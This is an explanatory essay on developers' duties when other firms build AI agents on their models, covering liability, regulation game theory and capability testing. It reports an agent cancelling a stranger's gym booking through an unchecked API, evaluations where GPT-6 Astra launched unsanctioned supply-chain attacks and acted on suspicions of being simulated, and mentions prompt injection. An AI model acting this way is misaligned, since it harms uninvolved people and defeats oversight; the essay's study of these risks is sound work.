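# What AI model developers owe when other firms build agents on their models

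## Who does what when one company's model runs inside another company's agent?

An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Examples include coding assistants that edit and run programs and personal assistants that book appointments. Few firms that sell or use agents train their own model, because training a leading one costs far more than most firms can afford. Most build on a model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the resulting agent is the work of at least two organisations.

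Companies that train AI models also test them, and the tests sometimes show that a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. The developer then knows that agents other firms build on the model may be able to do the same, although it will not run those agents and may never hear of most of them. Lawmakers, courts and the companies themselves have only partly settled what the developer owes in that position. Some possible duties are already law in Europe and some American states, while others are companies' voluntary promises or proposals.

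### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that someone turns a model into an agent by giving it a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search. The software that connects these parts is called the scaffold, or the harness in benchmark reports.

In a typical step of an agent's work, the scaffold sends the model the user's request, the standing instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one that fetches a page, runs a command or sends a message. The scaffold, an ordinary program, carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer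 or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

The scaffold, not the model, therefore interacts directly with outside systems. What it can do there also depends on its credentials (the passwords, login tokens and keys that get it into other services) and its permissions (the rules on which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval). The same model can therefore be harmless in one scaffold and risky in another. For example, an agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot cancel anyone's appointment, even if the model outputs an instruction to do so.

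OpenClaw, a free scaffold by the programmer Peter Steinberger, is at the permissive end of the range. It came out in November 2025 under another name and spread quickly. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user picks the model; the reviewer in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* chose Anthropic's Claude but could have chosen ChatGPT. Users can also add "skills", small programs written by other users. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* points out that the software stored credentials unencrypted, and that instructions hidden in a web page could lead such an agent to give away personal data. When such an agent does something harmful, the cause may lie in the model, the scaffold, an add-on,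 the user's request, or a stranger's web page.

### The three roles

The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. EU law calls the developer the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The agent builder connects someone else's model to tools, data and instructions to make an agent. The deployer runs the agent and gives it access and tasks. A firm can hold more than one role. A bank that builds its own customer-service agent on another company's model is both builder and deployer. Anthropic and OpenAI are builders as well as developers, because they sell finished agents as well as models.

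Lawyers sometimes divide the chain into more roles. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, lists seven kinds of actor. Besides developers, builders and deployers, it includes suppliers of individual tools, platforms on which builders assemble agents, end users, and third parties whom an agent affects. Third parties are important in what follows because they usually have no agreement with the developer and no say in how the agent is set up.

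### Three ways to reach a model

Most builders reach a model through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the scaffold exchanges text with it over the internet. Other builders go through a cloud reseller such as Amazon or Microsoft, which usually runs the model on its own machines and deals with the customer directly. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, builders can instead download them and run the model on any sufficiently powerful computer. Such models are called open-weight.

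How much the developer can still do after releasing a model depends on how other firms access it. The table shows the typical division of responsibilities, but contracts can change it, especially on how long anyone may keep customers' text and who may read it.

| Access | Who | Can see | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Text going into and out of the model, including tool requests | The model, its safeguards, the terms of use | One customer's access, or a model version for everyone |
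| Developer's API | Agent builder | Its scaffold; the agent's logs, if it hosts the agent | Scaffold, tools, standing instructions, choice of model | The agent, if it hosts it |
| Developer's API | Deployer | Tasks, results, effects on its own systems | Tasks, credentials, permissions | Its own agent |
| Cloud reseller | Developer | Usually only what the reseller passes on | The model's training and later versions | Supply to the reseller |
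| Cloud reseller | Reseller | Text going in and out, within its privacy terms | Filters and account checks | One customer's access |
| Cloud reseller | Agent builder, deployer | As with the API | As with the API | As with the API |
| Downloaded weights | Developer | Nothing, unless someone reports back | Later versions only | Nothing that others have already downloaded |
| Downloaded weights | Agent builder | Everything on machines it runs | The model itself, its safeguards, the scaffold | Its own copies |
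| Downloaded weights | Deployer | Everything, if it hosts the model; otherwise as with the API | The model too, if it hosts it | Its own agent |

Even in the first row, the developer sees less than it appears to. It receives the text of a tool request, but it learns what happened on the other system only if the scaffold sends the result back, and it may not know whether the customer had permission to use that system. A request to cancel a booking looks much the same whoever's booking it is. The deployer is usually better able to tell whether an action is permitted, but less able to judge what the model can do.

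Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises a mixed case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in a cloud company's data centre, and the agent harms another firm. The model's developer can do nothing about the agent, while the cloud company could stop it at once but had no part in making the model.

### The fitness-class case

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man's AI assistant had hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a class. The story spread worldwide in a few days, mostly through retellings of ABC's account, and some details changed.

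Andrew Bird of Melbourne was running OpenClaw as a personal assistant in April when he asked it to book him into a popular class, according to a BBC report that SigmaLive published as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The agent said it had booked him in months ahead, further than the gym's rules allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that the booking system's API didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation, and that it had tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Bird was now third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write a warning to the booking software's supplier.

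According to most outlets, Bird's second message asked whether he could move up the list. The agent ran a live test on a stranger's booking to find out. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent took the first place for him, which does not match the agent's message that he had moved from fourth to third.

Every account that names the agent's model points to Anthropic's Claude. The BBC, following Bird, gives the version as Claude Opus 4.6, and so does the programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the agent's message under that name in a short note of 10 August (Willison 2026). Steinberger told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that nobody had specified the precise model (*AI agent hacks gym to book workout*). He added that any scaffold could do the same and that the latest models from the top laboratories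 will usually refuse this sort of thing. He has an obvious interest in saying that any scaffold could do it, though he is probably right.

It is less clear whose agent it was. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* lists both Anthropic and Steinberger as developers and Bird as the deployer. By the definitions above, Anthropic is the developer and Bird, a private person, is the deployer. A firm would normally fill that role, but no company was operating this agent as a service. The builder's role is split between Steinberger, who wrote the scaffold and gave it away, and Bird, who connected it to a model, a set of accounts and a task.

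The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* says Bird probably used an API key or Claude's command-line program. Either would normally have sent the text of each step through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic had at least the technical means to see the requests and close the account. Steinberger could do neither, because his program ran on Bird's equipment. The newspaper also says that in April Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using their subscriptions directly in outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw, which shows how much a developer can change for other people's agents while it hosts the model.

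No independent source has confirmed the central facts. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, issued a notice the next day, but ASD (2026) repeats ABC's report and draws lessons from it without claiming to have checked it. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the software company refused to discuss specific security matters. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that Anthropic did not respond. Bird has deleted his original blog post and turned down a BBC interview. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and readers have cited that as a reason to doubt the story. IBTimes UK found no charges and no police force or regulator that had publicly called the incident an attack.

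The remaining evidence is one man's account and the messages from his agent that ABC published. The account is plausible, because missing authorisation checks are a common flaw and current models can find them. It is still an allegation, and "hacked" is the press's word for it. The case is useful mainly because its roles are easy to describe.

### Dangerous capabilities, and knowing about them

A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if an agent used it without authorization. Hacking and help with biological weapons are the standard examples. An agent that notices a server does not check who is making a request, and acts on that, may only cause someone to lose a place on a waiting list, but the same ability would be a serious matter in a hospital's records system.

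A developer counts as knowing about a capability if it has found it, typically in its own tests (actual knowledge), or if it would have found it with reasonable care, whether or not it looked (constructive knowledge). Lawyers use constructive knowledge so that nobody gains by choosing not to look. The idea appears throughout negligence law, where IMDA describes foreseeability as what a reasonable person "knew or ought to have anticipated".

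IMDA's working group separated three things that a defendant might foresee: that some harm would occur, what type of harm, and how it would come about. Common-law courts generally ask about the first two but not the third. In the group's example, a company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may lose people money, and that is usually enough. Anthropic's testers probably did not foresee a pilates waiting list, but by the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model can exploit flaws in websites knows a good deal about the risk in the gym case. The group did not agree on how far this reasoning extends. Some members expected more autonomous agents to cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Others replied that everyone in the business already knows agents are unpredictable, and might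 be taken to have accepted the risk.

Only people and companies can have knowledge in this sense, which makes the requirement hard to apply when only a program had the relevant information. According to IBTimes UK, the three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that might fit the gym case all require that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and Bird had asked for a place in a class. A Singapore court faced a simpler version of the problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, after a glitch led trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program, while the dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the trades as a mistake. That software followed fixed rules, and IMDA considers it an open question whether the majority's test can work for an agent whose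 choices no programmer contemplated.

### Where a duty can come from

A developer's duty can have four sources. Statute is the most direct. A legislature requires something, such as a test or a report, and a regulator can usually punish a failure to comply before anyone is harmed. Under liability law, a court orders compensation after the harm, either because the defendant was careless towards someone to whom it owed care (negligence) or, in some places, because its product was defective, even if the defendant had been careful (strict product liability).

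Anthropic's terms bind the customers who agree to them and can settle in advance who bears which risk. But people outside a contract ordinarily cannot enforce it or lose rights because of it. The gym member who dropped off the waiting list, for example, could not have sued under the terms between Anthropic and Bird.

The fourth source is the developer's own published commitment, such as a safety framework that sets out which capabilities will trigger which precautions. A company can generally rewrite such a document, and often faces only embarrassment for breaking it. The document gains legal force if a statute requires the company to follow what it has published, or if a court treats the document as evidence of what a careful developer does.

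A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce. A developer may also have moral or professional duties, even if no one can enforce them. The clearest statement of the professional duties is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary standard from the University of California, Berkeley. Under it, an organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. For developers, these tasks include using red teams, testers who attack the model as an adversary would, to search for dangerous capabilities, and telling downstream firms what they find.

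No one can fine a developer for ignoring the Berkeley standard, but the standard may still matter in a negligence case. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with what reasonable firms do, and courts rely partly on professional standards to judge that. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if those courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has not yet settled what reasonable practice is in any of these areas.

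## Why might a developer owe anything for an agent it does not run?

A company is not usually responsible for what other people do with its products. A knife maker does not compensate the victim of a stabbing. Anyone who wants to hold a model developer responsible for other firms' agents therefore has to explain why this case is different. The usual reasons are that the developer knows the hazard best, that only it can change the model, that one fix reaches every agent builder, and that it profits from the use. Critics reply that the deployer chooses the tools and permissions, that the developer cannot see the context, that most dangerous abilities have lawful uses, and that a broad duty could suppress open models.

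### What the developer knows and can change

One argument is that the developer is better placed to know the model's weaknesses. The computer scientist Benjamin Laufer makes it in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, using the example of a company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries against clinical cases, arrange human review and monitor errors, but it cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model. This gap in knowledge is probably wider for dangerous capabilities. A firm that sells note-taking software has little reason to test whether the model can break into servers, and it may not employ anyone able to run that test.

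But once the developer has told builders what it found, they know it too. The argument from the developer's knowledge therefore gives it a good reason to look for dangers and report them, but a weaker reason to do anything more.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that people should answer for the choices they control. For a model developer, he lists training, capability testing, documentation and the decision to release. A builder that uses the model through an API can add filters and instructions, but the underlying ability stays in the model. Retraining often makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, and a firm that holds the weights may be able to reverse the retraining.

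A repair to a hosted model reaches every builder that uses it, including those that never knew about the problem. Mistakes reach everyone too, so if the new version refuses too many requests, every lawful user is worse off. With an open-weight model, the repair reaches only the people who download the new version.

Profit is the weakest of the four reasons. A developer that charges by the amount of text its model processes earns money from harmful tasks as well as useful ones, but so do the cloud company and the electricity supplier. Buytaert mentions that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar profits from the drink, but the stronger reason to hold it liable is that it could see the customer was drunk and refuse to serve him. Profit is also no reason to impose duties on a developer that gives its model away.

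### What the deployer controls

Buytaert's post on dri.es also clearly makes the case for looking beyond the developer to the people who set up the systems an agent works in. They can prevent harm that the developer never hears about. A publishing system, for example, determines whether an agent may delete an article, whether anyone can restore it, and whether a record of the deletion remains.

He does not conclude that developers owe nothing. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but when someone privately reports a security flaw, the project prepares a fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Model developers could similarly have definite responsibilities for their own part of the work without being responsible for every use of their models.

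Permissions can also block too much. In the gym case, read-only access to the booking system would have prevented the cancellation, but also the booking Bird wanted. Requiring his approval for every change would have worked better but made the assistant less convenient.

A developer lacks context about how its model is used, which is a serious objection to any duty to prevent each harmful act. Laufer accepts that a developer cannot anticipate every clinical use of its model. The objection is weaker against a duty concerning a general ability, such as exploiting flaws in websites, because under negligence law usually only the type of harm must be foreseeable.

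Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that could not find missing authorisation checks would be less useful to the security staff whose job is to look for them. *AI regulation is coming to your state*, from the think tank FREOPP, raises a related objection to new duties. It argues that existing law already covers most harmful conduct, including fraud, discrimination and defamation, and that legislators should explain what the law misses before they add to it. Legislators may have an answer for agents, since computer offences that depend on what a person knew may not cover access that nobody intended. FREOPP's preference for narrow rules is still sensible. A duty to check who is using a risky function, for example, burdens lawful users less than a duty to remove the function.

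The dispute over open models became heated in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run many AI models, organised a letter defending open weights, which Buytaert says more than 230 companies and organisations signed. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out and that Anthropic did not. He accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Buytaert reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied supporting a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests on sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

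Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia gains from the wide use of models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, but the worry about cost does not depend on either company's motives. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on a duty-of-care bill that US senators were drafting in September 2026, argues that the largest laboratories can pay for lawyers, compliance staff and outside audits more easily than developers of open models can. Limiting the duty to models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small developers, but not one whose model is highly capable. In that case, lawmakers would have to choose between openness and caution.

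### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Responsibility could go to whichever party, the developer or the deployer, can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, call that party the cheapest cost avoider. Making it responsible should prevent the most harm for the money spent.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 400 firms run agents on one model, which sometimes alters strangers' records when a website fails to check who is asking. Over the model's commercial life, the expected harm is $5,000 per firm. The developer can retrain the model for $600,000, which would prevent four-fifths of the harm ($4,000 per firm, or $1.6 million in total). Each firm could instead install its own control, with the same effect, for $5,000, or $2 million across all the firms.

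The developer's repair costs less than the firms' separate controls and less than the harm it prevents. The separate controls are not worth buying, because each firm would spend $5,000 to avoid $4,000 of harm. If only deployers were responsible, a deployer that weighed its costs would install nothing and pay for the accidents. In theory, the 400 firms could each pay the developer $1,500 to make the repair, but they would first have to find one another and agree. With fewer than 120 firms, the separate controls would cost less in total than the repair.

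Suppose the same firms have given their agents credentials that can delete customer records, although the agents only need to read them. Switching to read-only credentials would cost each firm $200, or $80,000 in total for all 400. The developer would again have to spend $600,000 on training. It also could not tell wanted deletions from unwanted ones, so its model would refuse some deletions that other customers need. In this case the deployers should act, even though a change to the model would reach all of them at once.

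Real costs are harder to establish, because the developer knows its own costs better than a court or regulator does and has a reason to exaggerate them. Sometimes both parties should act. In the first example, $1,000 of expected harm per firm remains after the repair, so a $200 control that halved it would still be worthwhile. Someone outside the chain may even be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. In the gym case, that was probably the booking software's supplier, which could have added a proper authorisation check, although this would have protected only one of the many systems an agent might use.

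### When a rule on one firm makes another do less

A firm may take fewer precautions if it expects another firm to take more, but the comparison of costs treats each firm's precautions as fixed. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the analogy of a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their large suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their checks because they know the restaurants must inspect the food.

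Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turned this idea into a mathematical game between a developer and a firm that adapts its model for a particular market, which corresponds roughly to the agent builder. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the builder's finished product, or for both.
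2. The developer decides how much safety to build in, or drops out.
3. The builder sees the result and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two firms share. If either has dropped out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the safety of the finished product. Call the developer's contribution *d* and the final level *s*. Each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

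- developer: *s*/2 − *d*²
- builder: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)²

Without a rule, the builder adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. It stops at 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. The product's safety totals 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the firms were already achieving. If the developer contributes nothing, the builder must either supply the whole 0.49 or drop out. The builder still makes a profit of about 0.005 by supplying it, so it stays, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245. Without the rule, the developer would have earned only 0.125 by contributing nothing, because the builder would have stopped at 0.25. The product is now slightly less safe than before, because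 the developer has cut its contribution by 0.25 and the builder has raised its own by only 0.24.

The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, always with an equal split of revenue.

| Minimum safety required | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
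| Finished product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Finished product 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer's model 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Model 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss can be larger than in the 0.49 case. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the finished product lowers its safety, and a minimum of 0.40 lowers it by a fifth. A strict rule on the builder alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit and contributes just enough to keep the builder from leaving.

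Safety rules that bind both the developer and the builder can leave both better off. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the builder moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The developer would expect this and break its own promise too. A legal minimum for each firm makes the promises credible.

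In the full game, the firms can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove in a later version of the paper that some weak rule on the builder lowers safety in this game whenever the firms would have invested in both qualities without regulation and neither investment makes the other too expensive. Weak rules on both firms can also lower safety, but a rule on the developer alone does not. In a set of 49,686 simulated games, the effect appeared under all three methods the researchers tried for letting the firms negotiate how to split the revenue.

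These results depend on the assumption that the two firms' safety work adds together, so that a builder can supply whatever the developer leaves out. This is plausible for filtering harmful text, but much less so for removing a hacking ability from the model, which a builder using an API cannot do. If a rule requires something only a developer can provide, builders must find a developer that provides it, so a rule that applies only to builders may still make developers do more.

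The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. The researchers note that if customers pay only for performance, a weak rule cannot lower safety, because the firms would not have invested in it anyway. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recalls the car industry's old belief that "Safety doesn't sell". Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. Buyers of AI agents will probably pay to protect their own files, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers, such as the other members of a gym. For harm to strangers, the greater danger is that neither firm will do much to prevent it without a rule.

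Competition could also change these results, because the proofs cover one developer and one builder, while real developers have rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a different model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. That model has no downstream builders, but it suggests that developers might do less than Laufer's game predicts, even without a rule they could use as an excuse.

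Laufer's game gives lawmakers a reason to be wary of putting all the duties on downstream firms. Laufer does not present it as a measurement of any existing law, and it does not show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, similarly recommend that policymakers constrain firms across the whole chain.

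### Should responsibility rise with autonomy?

Another proposal would divide responsibility according to how independently the agent works. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the European think tank Interface, borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, while a car is driving itself, the person in charge is not criminally liable for how it drives, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

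Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user stays mainly responsible. At level 5, it decides and acts with little human involvement, and developers and providers bear more of the liability. Responsibility is less clear at level 3, where the paper's summary describes it as starting to shift but the main text treats the user as still in charge.

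The gym agent probably belongs at level 3 or 4. Bird decided when it should act, but the agent chose the method and had access to the open web. The proposal therefore gives no clear answer in the case most people have heard of.

It also uses "developer" for both the company that trains the model and the firm that writes the scaffold, and would often hold them jointly responsible. This helps victims, who would not have to work out which firm was at fault, but it leaves open how the two should share the cost. The comparison with cars does not settle that question, because a carmaker sells a finished vehicle and decides how much the vehicle can do alone, while a model developer often sells only a component. The same model can work at level 2 in a product that asks permission before every action and at level 5 in one that never asks. If responsibility moved to the model's developer as autonomy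 rose, a builder could reduce its share by removing the approval step.

Interface sees a similar danger with users, who might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if the law protected them from the consequences. It wants both users and developers to keep some responsibility. It acknowledges that Britain requires official authorisation for self-driving cars while no similar system exists for agents, and that researchers do not yet have good ways to measure an agent's autonomy. When the paper came out, the 2024 Act had not yet been tested in practice on British roads.

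A fairer rule would assign responsibility based on who removed the human check. A developer that advertises its model for long unsupervised work, or sells a finished agent with approvals switched off, helps make the agent autonomous and should be responsible for more of what it does. If the developer recommended approvals and the builder turned them off, the builder should bear more of the responsibility.

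## How hard must a developer look for dangerous capabilities before others build on the model?

The developer is usually best placed to find a model's dangers, which is a good reason to require it to look for them. Deciding when it has looked hard enough is more difficult, because a tester can always try another tool, a longer run or a better scaffold, and any of these may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. The developer also has to stop testing at some point to release the model, while agent builders keep improving their scaffolds for as long as the model is available.

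### How a capability evaluation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes these evaluations as procedures for finding out whether a model could increase risks to the public, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers start from a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause harm and how the model would contribute. OpenAI considered two for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In one, criminals use the model to attack well-defended systems, which calls for a test of the model's capabilities. In the other, the model takes unauthorised actions of its own, so testers need to examine how it tends to behave.

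Testers can't try these scenarios on real victims, so they build tasks that stand in for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and it succeeds if it gains administrative control of the research division's systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI planted no attack route for the agents to find and gave them only the objective.

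The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers supply tools, a scaffold and a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), then let the agent try several times. The results depend heavily on the token budget. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still rising at the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded a failure.

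Testers need results with the safeguards on, to see what an ordinary customer can get from the model, and with them off, to see what someone could get by defeating them. Defeating them is still a realistic prospect. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off.

The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, and crossing one usually triggers extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such frameworks. A threshold often describes an ability rather than a score, so someone has to judge whether the results meet it. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its "critical" level for hacking after an investigation of what the model could do to well-defended software.

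Finally, the developer should leave a margin for scaffolds that do not exist yet. AISI presented the Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do, and said that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

Other features of the same test probably made it too easy. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of the usual defences for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A developer therefore has to correct for test conditions like these as well as add a margin for better scaffolds.

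### One model, two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* showed how much a harness can change a model's results. It gives Astra's scores on two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark in which an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions.

On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The table shows each run's score, and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars, at six settings for how much the model reasons.

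| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

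Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the Standard harness to 99.9% on a second harness the same day, with no change to the model. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra with no reasoning effort on the second harness scored 34 percentage points higher than Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness, and was cheaper to run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, since both scores came from that harness.

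OpenAI had run into the same problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's low scores puzzled its researchers, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The harness was the cause. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. What a model does in a different harness can evidently surprise its own developer.

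The effect on a hacking test could be smaller or larger than in these harmless games. AISI's results with bigger token budgets suggest that the same thing happens with hacking, at least to some extent.

A developer that tests its model only in its own scaffold measures one combination of model and software. That combination may be the strongest available, as it was here, because the developer knows its model's features better than outsiders do. But a builder may add something the developer never tried. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could execute its own code and wrote planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and the results of a builder's agent should be described the same way.

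A careful developer would run its strongest scaffold and at least one popular scaffold that it did not write, and keep raising the budget until the results level off. If the results are still rising when the money runs out, the developer has found only a lower limit on the model's ability and should not conclude that the model falls safely short of a threshold. Adding a fixed allowance for better scaffolds would not be enough, because no single correction fits both the 36-point gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses at maximum effort and the gap of more than 80 points at low effort.

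### Testing for what nobody asked for

An agent can also cause harm by going further than its instructions, as the gym agent apparently did. AISI tested Astra and two earlier OpenAI models for this tendency, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the tests. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target uses, so it can harm many people uninvolved in the original dispute or, here, the exercise.

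In each scenario, the agent had to solve a difficult security exercise on a small set of listed machines. Earlier attempts had failed, and an internet connection appeared to have been left open by accident. AISI wanted to know whether the agent would keep to the exercise or attack outsiders' software to solve it. Other language models simulated the result of every tool request, so the agent could not reach any real systems. A model wrote 100 scenarios to AISI's instructions, and AISI ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns per run. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally detect and block such activity.

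In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders in any scenario, and AISI found no sign that the prompts had encouraged it.

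The standard instructions listed what was in scope without expressly forbidding everything else. For the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds, AISI therefore added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement from one sentence, but a builder could hardly accept a failure in about one run in twelve if the systems were real.

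The 29.2% rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would do this, because AISI designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and left out the filters that should stop it. Souly and colleagues identify the main weakness as simulation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that its surroundings are fake. Astra often reasoned about whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and claimed to have found simulation errors that did not exist. The true rate within these scenarios could be higher than 29.2%, because some runs reached their limit while an attack was still under way.

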